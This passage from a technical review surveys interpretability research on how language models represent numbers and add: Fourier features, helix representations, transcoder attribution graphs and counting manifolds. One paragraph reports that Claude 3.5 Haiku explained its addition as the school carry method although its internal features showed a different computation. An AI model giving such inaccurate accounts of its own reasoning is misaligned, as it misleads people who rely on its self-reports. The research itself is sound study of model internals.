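Zhou and colleagues tested this division of labour by filtering waves out. Removing long waves from the MLP outputs reduced accuracy to 36%, and the model was typically wrong by 10, 50 or 100, with the last digit still right. Removing short waves from the attention outputs reduced accuracy to 78%, with errors smaller than 6. They conclude that MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer while attention determines its remainder. Their figures suggest more overlap. Removing short waves from the MLPs alone left accuracy at 98%, but removing them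 from both kinds of block reduced it to 27%, far lower than the separate effects would suggest. The MLPs must be a second source of information about the last digit, which filtering the MLPs alone doesn't reveal.

The periodic features come from training on ordinary text. GPT-2-small reached only 54% accuracy when trained on addition from scratch, but it reached 100% when it started with the number embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens on entry) of a pretrained model. The same features also appeared in GPT-J and Phi-2, which were given four worked examples but no further training. This partly answers Nikankin and colleagues' objection that Fourier features might be a product of extra training on arithmetic.

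Periodicity alone is weak evidence of a mechanism. A later paper by the same four researchers and a fifth, *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model examined, and even in the raw frequencies of numbers in text. The researchers also trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on identical text. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, had a stronger period-10 wave in its number embeddings than a transformer did. But a linear classifier did no better than chance at identifying a number's last digit from the LSTM's embeddings, while it scored 85 with the transformer's, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

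A spike measures only how far apart the groups' average positions are. Numbers ending in 3 and numbers ending in 4 can have clearly different averages, but if each group is widely scattered along the line between those averages, they overlap and a classifier can't separate them. A convincing case for geometry therefore needs interventions on the geometric features themselves.

### The generalised helix

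Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, made such interventions in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They used sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, of which the models solved 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% respectively. In GPT-J's residual stream after the first layer, they found the familiar waves together with a straight-line trend, a direction along which the numbers from 0 to 99 lie roughly in order. They combined the two in one formula for the vector that represents a number *a*:

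$$h_a = C\,B(a)^T, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]$$

The periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100. With only one period, the numbers would trace an ordinary helix, going round a circle while moving steadily along a line. The researchers call the four-period shape a generalised helix. It represents each number with nine values, and the matrix *C* assigns each value a direction in the residual stream.

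The spectrum suggested the first three periods. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose 100 partly for its strength and partly because people write numbers in base 10. The period-2 spike appeared when they analysed the numbers from 0 to 359 but vanished when they included 360. Later tests supported keeping period 2.

To fit the formula, they first compressed the residual stream to 100 dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. They then used linear regression to find the coefficients that best predict the compressed vectors from the nine values, and converted the result back to the full residual stream.

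The main test was a form of activation patching. When the model is processing 13 + 48, for example, the researchers replace its vector for 13 with the helix's reconstruction of 27 and measure how much the logit for 75 rises. If the helix captures the information the model uses, the reconstruction should raise that logit almost as much as the model's real vector for 27 does. The researchers compared the helix with three other reconstructions: the nine main PCA components, the circles without the straight line, and a polynomial with nine terms. The table gives the largest rise at any layer of GPT-J for addition and five other tasks.

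| Task | Helix | PCA | Circles | Polynomial | Real vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 7.21 | 6.13 | 6.83 | 3.09 | 8.34 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 6.52 | 2.93 | 7.45 |
| *a* ÷ 5, rounded down | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 5.48 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.85 | 4.84 | 7.86 |
| *a* modulo 2 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 4.34 | 2.98 | 6.70 |

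For addition, the helix achieved 86% of the effect of the real vector and clearly beat PCA with the same number of dimensions. It also beat PCA on numbers left out of the fitting. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit just anything. Removing the helix's directions from the stream did about as much damage as removing the whole vector.

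The helix does worse than PCA on three of the six tasks (division, multiplication and the equation). The equation result is the most informative, because the model only has to repeat the number it was given, yet the helix still has just 68% of the real vector's effect. In division, the helix does no better than the polynomial. The models' representations of numbers must therefore have structure that the helix leaves out. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that other tasks may use such structure, and claim only that the models use the helix for addition.

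### Adding 27 and 48 on the clocks

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that language models add by a version of the Clock, and they describe four steps in GPT-J:

1. The model represents each number as a helix at that number's own position.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the final position.
3. MLP blocks 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum.
4. MLP blocks 19 to 27, with a few more heads, turn that helix into scores for the number tokens.

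On the period-10 clock, each unit is a tenth of a turn, or 36 degrees. In the sum 27 + 48, the hand for 27 goes round twice and stops at 7, or 252 degrees, and the hand for 48 stops at 8, or 288 degrees. The two angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of the digit 5. The other clocks work the same way.

| Period | 27 | 48 | Sum of angles | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
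| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 0° | a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 180° | last digit 5 |
| 100 | 97.2° | 172.8° | 270° | 75 |

The period-100 clock alone could identify any number from 0 to 99, but its numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a slight error would turn 75 into 74 or 76. The period-10 clock tolerates errors up to 18 degrees. If it fixes the last digit as 5, the period-100 clock only has to distinguish 75 from 65 and 85. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use clocks because they protect against noise in this way. As a preliminary check, they fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number representations and added numbers by their positions along it. The line fit very closely ($R^2$ = 0.997), but this method got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself.

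This procedure has no step for carrying a 1 from the units to the tens, because the period-100 angles already include the carry. The four clocks alone can't distinguish sums above 99 from smaller ones, because numbers like 37 and 137 have the same position on all four. The straight-line part of the helix could separate them. The researchers also found a period of 200 in the output of many neurons, which would separate them too.

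The evidence for the middle steps comes from patching individual components. Twenty of GPT-J's 448 attention heads provide 84% of the effect of all of them. Eleven of these mainly pass on the helices of the two numbers, five send the helix of the sum towards the output, and four do some of both. MLP blocks 14 to 18 affect the logits mostly through later components, and the sum helix describes their outputs increasingly well. From block 19 onwards, more of the effect on the logits is direct and the sum helix fits less well.

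### Neurons as readers of the helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark also reinterpret individual neurons. Using a fast approximation to patching, they ranked the neurons in GPT-J by their effect on addition. When they kept the top 1% (4,587 neurons) and replaced the others with their averages, the model still solved 80% of the prompts. They then plotted each top neuron's preactivation, its input before the nonlinearity, for every pair of numbers. The plots showed stripes that repeat with *a*, *b* or *a* + *b*, most often with the periods of the helix. They therefore modelled each preactivation as

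$$N(a,b) = \sum_{t\,\in\,\{a,\,b,\,a+b\}} \left[ c_t\,t + \sum_{T\,\in\,\{2,5,10,100\}} c_{T,t}\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi}{T}(t-d_{T,t})\right) \right]$$

This gives 27 adjustable values per neuron to describe its input on 10,000 prompts. When the researchers replaced the neurons' real inputs with these fitted ones, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real ones. On this view, a neuron that looks like a remainder detector is responding to one of the clocks.

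The 75% is less independent of the earlier results than it seems, because a neuron's preactivation in GPT-J is a weighted sum of the coordinates of the residual stream. If the stream holds helices for *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, every neuron that reads from it will have an input of this form, whatever its role. The fits therefore describe the neurons' inputs. The heuristics study labelled neurons by their activations after the nonlinearity and the tokens they promote, so the two studies describe different stages of a neuron's computation. The geometric description is less tidy for the neurons' outputs. The 693 neurons with the largest direct effects promote and suppress number tokens periodically, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found these patterns too complex to describe with simple trigonometric functions.

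### What the helix study leaves open

The biggest gap is in the third step, where two helices become one. The residual stream can add vectors, but this doesn't add their angles. On the period-10 clock, 27 is at (−0.31, −0.95) and 48 is at (0.31, −0.95). Their vector sum, (0, −1.90), points to 270 degrees, halfway between them, but the correct answer, 75, is at 180 degrees. Getting from one direction to the other requires a nonlinear step. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use the trigonometric identity from the small networks, but they could not isolate this computation. They have therefore not shown that GPT-J uses the Clock rather than the Pizza, which starts from the same halfway direction.

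"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" treats the sum helix at the final position as compelling evidence that all three models use the Clock algorithm. But if a model represents numbers as helices, its answer will probably be a helix however the model computed it. A set of crude rules that together produced the right helix would pass the same test. The result is therefore good evidence of how the models represent the answer, but much weaker evidence of how they compute it.

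The sum helix also matters less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, although the helix for the first number works well there. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama may use additional algorithms, perhaps because of its gated MLPs, and they note that some neurons in the heuristics study's plots for Llama3-8B look unlike those they found in GPT-J. The most detailed evidence for heuristics comes from Llama and the most detailed evidence for the Clock from GPT-J, so part of the disagreement may come from differences between the models. The studies also used different number ranges. The helix study stopped at 99, just before GPT-J's representation changes abruptly at 100, while the heuristics study plotted neurons for numbers up to 300.

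Fourier features affect Llama's answers, even if the full Clock is in doubt. Feucht and colleagues trained probes to find these features in addition prompts, then used the probes to alter the model's internal state on other tasks involving cyclic concepts. The changes steered the model's answers towards the numbers they had chosen. *Close enough?*, a 2026 study of multiplication errors, also cites work that found sinusoidal number representations across several model families and predicted a model's accuracy from how closely its answer followed the sinusoidal form.

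There are also signs of a more conventional method, in which the model adds column by column and carries. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) trained linear classifiers to detect carries in three-digit sums in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and by layer 19 they were almost perfect at all three decimal places. This is some evidence for the conventional method because a Clock with a long enough period doesn't need carries. But a classifier shows only that the information is available, and whether a sum involves a carry may follow from other things the model represents.

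GPT-J's mistakes are consistent with the clocks, but also with a bag of heuristics. When it gives a wrong number, the answer is too low by exactly 10 in 46% of cases and too high by 10 in 28%. Failed carrying does not seem to be the cause, because sums that needed a carry were not overrepresented among the answers that were 10 too low. A natural explanation is that the period-10 clock is right and the model misreads the period-100 clock by 36 degrees. However, a bag of heuristics with strong rules for the last digit and weak rules for the answer's range would make the same mistakes.

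### Models that write one digit at a time

GPT-J and Llama treat a number of this size as a single token, but Qwen3-4B reads and writes each digit separately. In *The Shape of Addition* (2026), Wen, Zhu and colleagues had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers and examined the final layer's output just before the model wrote each digit. These output vectors form ten clusters, one for each possible next digit, and each cluster divides further by the carry into that column. Vectors with the same column sum lie along a path that crosses neighbouring clusters. For example, a column sum of 1 leads to the digit 1 with no carry, 2 with a carry of 1, and 3 with a carry of 2. Most of the model's errors occur when the vector lies between clusters on one of these paths.

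Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. They call this quantity the carry potential, Φ. In 123 + 392 + 136, the digits to the right of the hundreds column add up to 23 + 92 + 36 = 151. This is 1.51 hundreds, so Φ is 1.51 and the correct carry is 1. The model's carry is

$$\hat{c} = \lfloor \Phi + \varepsilon \rfloor$$

where ε is random noise with standard deviation σ. Noise hardly matters when Φ is 1.51, but when it is 1.98 a small upward error changes the carry from 1 to 2. With the researchers' estimate of σ = 0.05, this would happen about a third of the time. The model's errors did peak when Φ was near a whole number and almost disappear halfway between, and the formula explained 80% of the variation in the error rate. The estimated noise rose to 0.12 for four numbers and 0.25 for five.

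Unlike the helix study, this predicts which sums a model will get wrong. It does not establish that the model represents a continuous carry. A model that estimated the carry from only the next one or two columns would also fail mainly when Φ is close to a whole number, because those are the sums in which more distant columns decide the carry.

The researchers' interventions don't settle this either. In one, they pushed the final-layer vector from the cluster for "digit 4, carry 1" towards the cluster for "digit 5, carry 2". The output switched from 4 to 5, and vectors near the boundary needed a smaller push. But the two clusters differ in the digit as well as the carry, and at the last layer any push towards 5 should favour 5. A correction experiment is more informative. The researchers trained one probe to read the column sum and another to read Φ, and overrode the model's digit when it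 was inconsistent with both. Accuracy per digit rose from 86.3% to 89.6%. In a stricter version of the method, supplying the true carry raised accuracy to 96.0%, while supplying the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%. The carry is therefore the less reliable signal, at least as the probes read them.

Wen and colleagues depart from the clock picture on one point. On a clock face 9 is next to 0, but in their data the two digits are at opposite ends of a chain. They present this as a refinement of the helix and use it to explain why the model's errors are usually off by one and rarely confuse 9 with 0. Both findings can be true because they concern different stages. Wen and colleagues looked mainly at the last layer, where the model is choosing between ten output tokens. In GPT-J, the Clock would have finished the addition by then, and the last blocks would be turning the result into scores.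 A circle could exist in Qwen's middle layers and be gone by the end. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on probes and two-dimensional projections and have not located the circuit that does the adding.

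## The case for learned sparse features

Kantamneni and Tegmark had to propose a shape for how a model represents numbers before they could test it. Dictionary learning doesn't require such a proposal, because an auxiliary network learns the units, called dictionary features, from the model's activity. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to a single thing the model represents. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used dictionary features to trace how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model adds two numbers.

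### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes a vector *x* of the model's activity, usually from the residual stream, turns it into a longer list of feature activations *f*, and then tries to rebuild *x* from the list. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, write the two steps as

$$f = \sigma(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

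The encoder matrix $W_e$ reads the features from the vector, σ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU, and the decoder matrix $W_d$ holds one direction for each feature. Leaving out the constant $b_d$, the rebuilt vector is a sum of these directions, each scaled by its feature's activation. Training minimises

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

where *S* measures the total feature activity, for example by adding up the activations, and λ sets how much that activity costs.

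*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the reconstruction term stops the encoder from producing sparse labels that lose the content of the original vector, and the sparsity term stops it from using many small activations on every input. A higher λ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction, so researchers have to choose the balance.

A small example shows why a sparsity penalty might separate properties that a polysemantic neuron mixes. Suppose a property A gives two neurons the activations (0.8, 0.6), and an unrelated property B gives them (0.6, 0.8), so both neurons respond to both properties. A dictionary whose directions are the two neurons can rebuild either vector perfectly, with activations that add up to 1.4. A dictionary with one direction for A and one for B can also rebuild either vector perfectly, but with only one active feature, whose activation is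 1, so the sparsity penalty favours it.

This works only if A and B often occur separately. If they always occurred together, one direction for the pair would be enough. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives a general condition of this kind and concludes that dictionary learning stably extracts features that are sparse and independent. A dictionary can also have many more features than the vector has dimensions, so it might undo superposition, which rotating the axes cannot do. But this assumes that the model represents separate properties along separate directions, which may not hold for a quantity that varies continuously, such as the size of a number.

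### From activity to computation

A sparse autoencoder describes the model's activity at one point, but not the step that produced it. A transcoder learns the step. Its encoder reads the input *x* of an MLP block, and its decoder has to produce the block's output *m*:

$$f = \sigma(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{m} = W_d f + b_d, \qquad L = \|m - \hat{m}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

A transcoder has the same form as the MLP block, but with far more neurons, far fewer of which are active. Each transcoder feature is therefore in effect a replacement neuron. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) tested transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders. Transcoders also make it easier to trace how features affect one another. If researchers hold the model's attention patterns and normalisation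 factors fixed, only linear steps remain between one feature's output and the next feature's input, so they can calculate how much each feature contributes to the next.

The Anthropic team used a variant called a cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. With $x^\ell$ for the stream at layer ℓ and $y^\ell$ for the MLP output there,

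$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. The loss adds the reconstruction errors of all layers to a sparsity penalty:

$$L = \sum_\ell \|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\!\left(c\,\|W_{dec,i}^\ell\|\, a_i^\ell\right)$$

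The tanh function levels off at 1, so a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the total penalty approximates a count of the active features.

Features in a cross-layer transcoder can write to many layers, which shortens the explanation because successive layers often strengthen the same information and one feature can stand for all of them. In one comparison, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps long with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary ones. But the shorter path can be wrong. When the model had to complete an analogy with Denmark, ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, while the cross-layer version did not. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy model with a known circuit, where the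 cross-layer transcoder represented a computation of several steps as a sum of single steps.

The largest dictionary for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and left a reconstruction error of 21.7%. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP blocks of a smaller, 18-layer model with their best dictionary for it, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. To study a particular prompt, they therefore add the missing part of each output back as a fixed "error node", which they can't interpret. They then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of the active features and their contributions to one another. They remove its least influential parts, group similar features by hand, and test the result by changing features in the original model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues estimate in the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large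 Language Model* (2025), that these graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Adding 36 and 59

One of the successful cases was the prompt "calc: 36+59=". For every feature active at the equals sign, the researchers drew an operand plot, a grid showing the feature's activity for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Nikankin and colleagues had plotted neurons the same way. A diagonal stripe means that the feature depends on the sum. A horizontal or vertical stripe means that it depends on one of the numbers, and a regular grid of dots means that it depends on the last digits of both.

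The features form two main parallel paths, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit. Each path has three stages.

| Stage | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Read a number | near 57 | ends in 9 |
| Match a pair of numbers | near 36 plus near 60 | ends in 6 plus ends in 9 |
| Describe the sum | near 92 | ends in 5 |

Neither path is enough by itself. But if the estimate of 92 is right to within 5, the answer lies between 87 and 97, and 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5. A third path of medium precision narrows the range further. As with the clocks, no step carries a 1 from the units to the tens, because the rough estimate already includes it. When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described the school method, including the carried 1. The attribution graph for that conversation contained the same features as before, so Haiku's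 description doesn't match what the researchers found.

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues set groups of features to the negative of their normal activity. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact. The model answered 98, which combines the last digit of 9 + 9 with the original tens digit. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning would give 92, and the researchers warn against reading much into such numbers. Suppressing the rough-size features of either number damaged the size path but did not affect the last digit.

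These results are good evidence that the two paths are separate, but weaker evidence for each feature's exact rule. The researchers often had to push features well below zero to change the output, which they attribute partly to mechanisms that their features miss. They also typically reported results for the intervention layer with the largest effect.

The middle stage, which they call lookup table features, has a mathematical explanation. Suppose a feature's input before the threshold, *p*, is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second. Then

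$$p(1,4) + p(2,3) = p(1,3) + p(2,4)$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" must exceed its threshold in both cases on the left. It must then also exceed its threshold in at least one case on the right, although those sums are 4 and 6. The feature therefore can't detect the sum directly from the two numbers, and an earlier stage has to recognise particular pairs. This constraint applies to simple neurons as well as transcoder features. A gated neuron like those in Llama can avoid it by multiplying two readings of its input, so a transcoder trained on a gated block might need lookup features that the block itself does not need.

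### The same features outside explicit sums

Lindsey and colleagues looked through ordinary text for places where the "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature was active, and many involved hidden additions. In a table of astronomical observations, one measurement began at minute 6 and the previous ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model had to predict an end at minute 45. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature was active before the year. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995.

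In the citation, the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers that both end in 9. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which fits the new feature's label because 9 + 9 ends in 8. This is stronger evidence than suppressing a feature, because the label can be used to predict which wrong answer the model will give. The swap changed the output mostly through the later features for the sum, and the lookup feature's direct effect was weak.

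A lookup feature does not always produce the final answer. On "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 make the model more likely to write 9, but features that detect an unfinished expression also let later parts of the model use the 9 as a step towards 27. How the model detects that a citation or a table requires addition remains unexplained.

### A method or a tidier set of heuristics

Ameisen and colleagues consider their results broadly consistent with those of Nikankin and colleagues. Many features promote all the answers that fit a simple pattern, and almost none represent the complete answer until the last layers. The new study adds the connections between the patterns, which the researchers say turn a "Bag of Heuristics" into a "Graph of Heuristics". They also examined the weights that link features directly, which are the same for every prompt, so the connections aren't specific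 to one sum. For example, features for sums ending in 5 receive input from the lookup features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8.

Much of this graph can be described briefly enough to count as a systematic method. "Add the last digits and drop the ten" generates every entry in the last-digit table, and "estimate the sum, then choose the nearest number with that last digit" describes how the paths combine. A model that followed both rules with a good enough estimate would always be right, and Haiku does answer all 10,000 sums correctly. Such a model would still use a memorised table for single digits, as most people do.

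The short description omits some influential features. Some promote numbers that begin with 9 or with 95, and another promotes "simple" numbers such as multiples of 100, along with a few others such as 360. Nobody has shown that the two rules alone would reproduce Haiku's accuracy, and the intervention evidence for Haiku comes mostly from one sum. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) set a much higher standard in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, where they verified the whole algorithm of a transformer trained specifically to add, including rare edge cases.

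It is also unclear whether the table comes from the model or the transcoder. In a joint report from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues warn that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures, and use addition as their example. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a helix where attribution graphs show lookup features. Transcoders are trained to preserve the information in a vector but not its geometric arrangement. Each graph also covers a single prompt, so researchers must compare many graphs to see a rule that holds for all sums. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues raise a similar doubt about rhymes. Models appear to find a rhyme for "bent" by combining features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", but the researchers can't yet say whether the model really works this way or the transcoder has split one feature into several.

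A transcoder that accurately imitates a network may still use a different mechanism. Researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread constructed toy examples where this happens even though the transcoder has to match the network's state after every step.

### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a later Anthropic study, compared features and geometry directly on a task where the relevant quantity is measurable. Many documents have a maximum line width, so a model continuing one must predict where each line breaks. It has to track the number of characters in the current line, infer the width from earlier lines, and judge whether the next word will fit. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks with high probability.

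In a dictionary of 10 million features, the researchers found ten that depend on the number of characters so far in the line. Each is active over a limited range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters, and the ranges overlap and grow wider further along the line. For most character counts, two of the ten features are active.

They then averaged the residual stream after the first layers for each count from 1 to 150, without using the features. The 150 averages lie along a smooth, twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. The curve is a one-dimensional manifold because the count alone determines a position on it. The directions of the ten features lie close to the curve, and combining two or three neighbouring directions reproduces almost all of it, with slight kinks near each feature.

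The curve's shape helps the model compare the count with the line width. Giving each of 150 counts its own dimension would take up too many dimensions, while a straight line would either crowd the counts together or require very long vectors. A curve can also be rotated. The model represents line widths on a similar curve, and certain attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The match is strongest just before the line is full. Several heads do this with different offsets, and their combined output encodes how many characters remain. In the model's late layers, the characters remaining and the length of the next word vary along almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

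Two interventions support the account. Removing the six-dimensional subspace had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. The researchers then took a prompt with 42 characters in its last line, where the next word, "aluminum", would not fit. They subtracted the average vector for 42 and added the average for another count *c*:

$$x_{\text{patched}} = x - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

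Making this change in only the six dimensions, at three early layers and the last two tokens, altered whether the model broke the line.

The result shows that the subspace carries the count, but not that the curve describes it better than the ten features do. The features reconstruct nearly the same vectors, so changing their activations to match a new count should have nearly the same effect. Gurnee and colleagues draw the same conclusion and describe the features and the curve as two views of one object. A change in the count can be described as some features becoming more active and others less, or as a point moving along the curve.

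Gurnee and colleagues think the feature and geometric descriptions have different drawbacks. Features leave researchers with many small pieces and many connections between them, which the paper calls a "complexity tax". For example, the rotation of one curve against another becomes a large table of weights between count features and width features. The geometric description is simpler, but it took more of the researchers' time and requires a quantity they can name and measure. They had first tried to find the mechanism by probing and patching, but made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They used only features for the parts of the task that depend on meaning.

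T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same structure in the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Most of the newer models represent the count along a smooth curve, and sparse autoencoders trained on Llama and Gemma contain features that each respond to a limited range of counts, like those in Haiku. A linear probe read the count best at layers 3 to 6 in most models and at layers 11 and 18 in two Gemma models, whereas in Haiku the count was already easy to read after layer 1. Three dimensions captured at least 94% of the variation in every model except GPT-2, which was also poor at predicting line breaks. GPT-2-XL predicted 20% of them correctly, against 64% for the much smaller Pythia-410m, so size alone does not explain the ability.

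T-Tech wrapped every document at 150 characters, so the character count and the number remaining always determined each other. The probes could have been decoding either one, which may partly explain why fewer dimensions were enough. T-Tech also did not intervene on the models, so the evidence that the curve affects line breaks still comes from Haiku.

### One variable in many pieces

A dictionary can turn a smooth curve into a list of separate features because doing so lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose a model represents a quantity as a point on a circle of radius 1, and the dictionary has four features, pointing up, down, left and right. A point halfway between up and right needs two features with activations of 0.71 each, a total of 1.41. With eight evenly spaced features, one points directly at it and needs an activation of only 1. The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, but the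 penalty is smaller with the larger dictionary. The larger dictionary also makes the model appear to represent twice as many things, although the circle hasn't changed.

Michaud and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on such a circle and found that the loss kept falling slowly until dozens of features were dividing up the circle. In a simulation where one common manifold behaved like this and every other feature was simple, a dictionary of 100 million features represented only 3 million distinct things, because most of its features divided the manifold more finely. It is uncertain whether real dictionaries do this. When the researchers let the points vary in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the splitting stopped early.

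The line-breaking study found little sign of runaway splitting. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the character count into very similar ranges, which Gurnee and colleagues take as evidence that the division is in some sense canonical. There was some splitting, with three features covering the same range of about 20 to 45 characters. One responded at every line width, one responded more strongly to wide lines, and one responded more strongly to nearly full lines.

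Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested five types of sparse autoencoder in Llama-3.1-8B on several continuous concepts, including temperature, colour and the days of the week. Ideally, a small fixed group of features would span a concept's whole manifold, with their activations changing smoothly along it. But every concept was spread over many more features than its geometry required, and some of those features were partly redundant. For calendar years, most of the autoencoders had some features for the last digit, active every ten years, and others for the decade.

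Those year features resemble the two paths in Haiku's addition, but they came from text that mentioned years and involved no addition. A dictionary may therefore split a number into last digit and rough size simply because of how the model represents numbers, regardless of how it uses them. The suppression experiments in Haiku don't rule this out, since a helix also has separate parts for the last digit and the overall size. The features for numbers beginning with 9 or 95 are harder to explain this way, because Ameisen and colleagues found that Fourier features cannot describe them.

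The objection to heuristic neurons was that ten apparent detectors might be a single angle split into ten ranges. This objection applies at least as strongly to dictionary features, because their training includes a penalty that encourages this splitting, while language models are normally trained without such a penalty on their neurons.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest grouping the pieces of a manifold based on which features tend to be active together and which exclude each other. Pieces of one manifold often exclude each other, because a temperature can't be both high and low. Without specifying the concepts in advance, they recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and also found an unexpected one for degrees of scientific uncertainty. They regard the method as a workaround because many features belong to more than one group, and they would prefer one that learned whole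 manifolds from the start.

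## The case for dividing up the weights

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders start from a model's activations, which are the intermediate results of its computation. The weights and nonlinearities carry out that computation, so some researchers look for a model's mechanisms by splitting up its weights, an approach called parameter decomposition.

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue that the weights are the natural place to look for mechanisms because training stores what a network learns in them. They treat all the weights as one long vector and look for a set of vectors that add up to it. If a network knows that the sky is blue, for example, one of these vectors should hold that fact, perhaps spread over many neurons and several layers. Removing that vector should affect the network's predictions about the sky and leave its other predictions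 unchanged.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out that a transcoder can reproduce an MLP block's outputs in ways that the much narrower block could not. By contrast, any combination of weight pieces is a set of weights that the original network could have had. Dividing up the weights therefore removes that source of error, but it doesn't identify the right pieces, because a matrix can be split in many ways.

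### Neurons as one division of the weights

The simplest piece of a matrix is a rank-one matrix, which consists of two vectors, *U* and *V*. Multiplying an input *x* by it gives

$$(U V^\top)x = (V \cdot x)\,U$$

The piece reads how strongly *x* points along *V* and writes that amount of *U*.

The neurons of an MLP block already divide its weights into pieces of this kind. In an ordinary block without gates, let $w_n$ be the input weights of neuron *n*, $v_n$ its output vector, and $e_n$ a vector with a 1 in position *n* and zeros elsewhere. The block's two matrices are then

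$$W_{\text{in}} = \sum_n e_n w_n^\top, \qquad W_{\text{out}} = \sum_n v_n e_n^\top$$

Each neuron supplies one rank-one piece of each matrix in its block, so a gated neuron, like those in Llama, supplies three. A study of individual neurons is therefore already a study of weight pieces, and this division is exact and needs no training. Braun and colleagues accept that a neuron-by-neuron description is perfectly accurate, but they object that it is unnecessarily long and that its parts are polysemantic.

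A learned division can use any directions it likes, so it might settle on the neurons or on something else. Adding up to the right matrix does not decide the matter. The matrix that leaves every two-dimensional vector unchanged, for example, splits into one piece for each axis, but it splits equally well along the diagonals:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix} + \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

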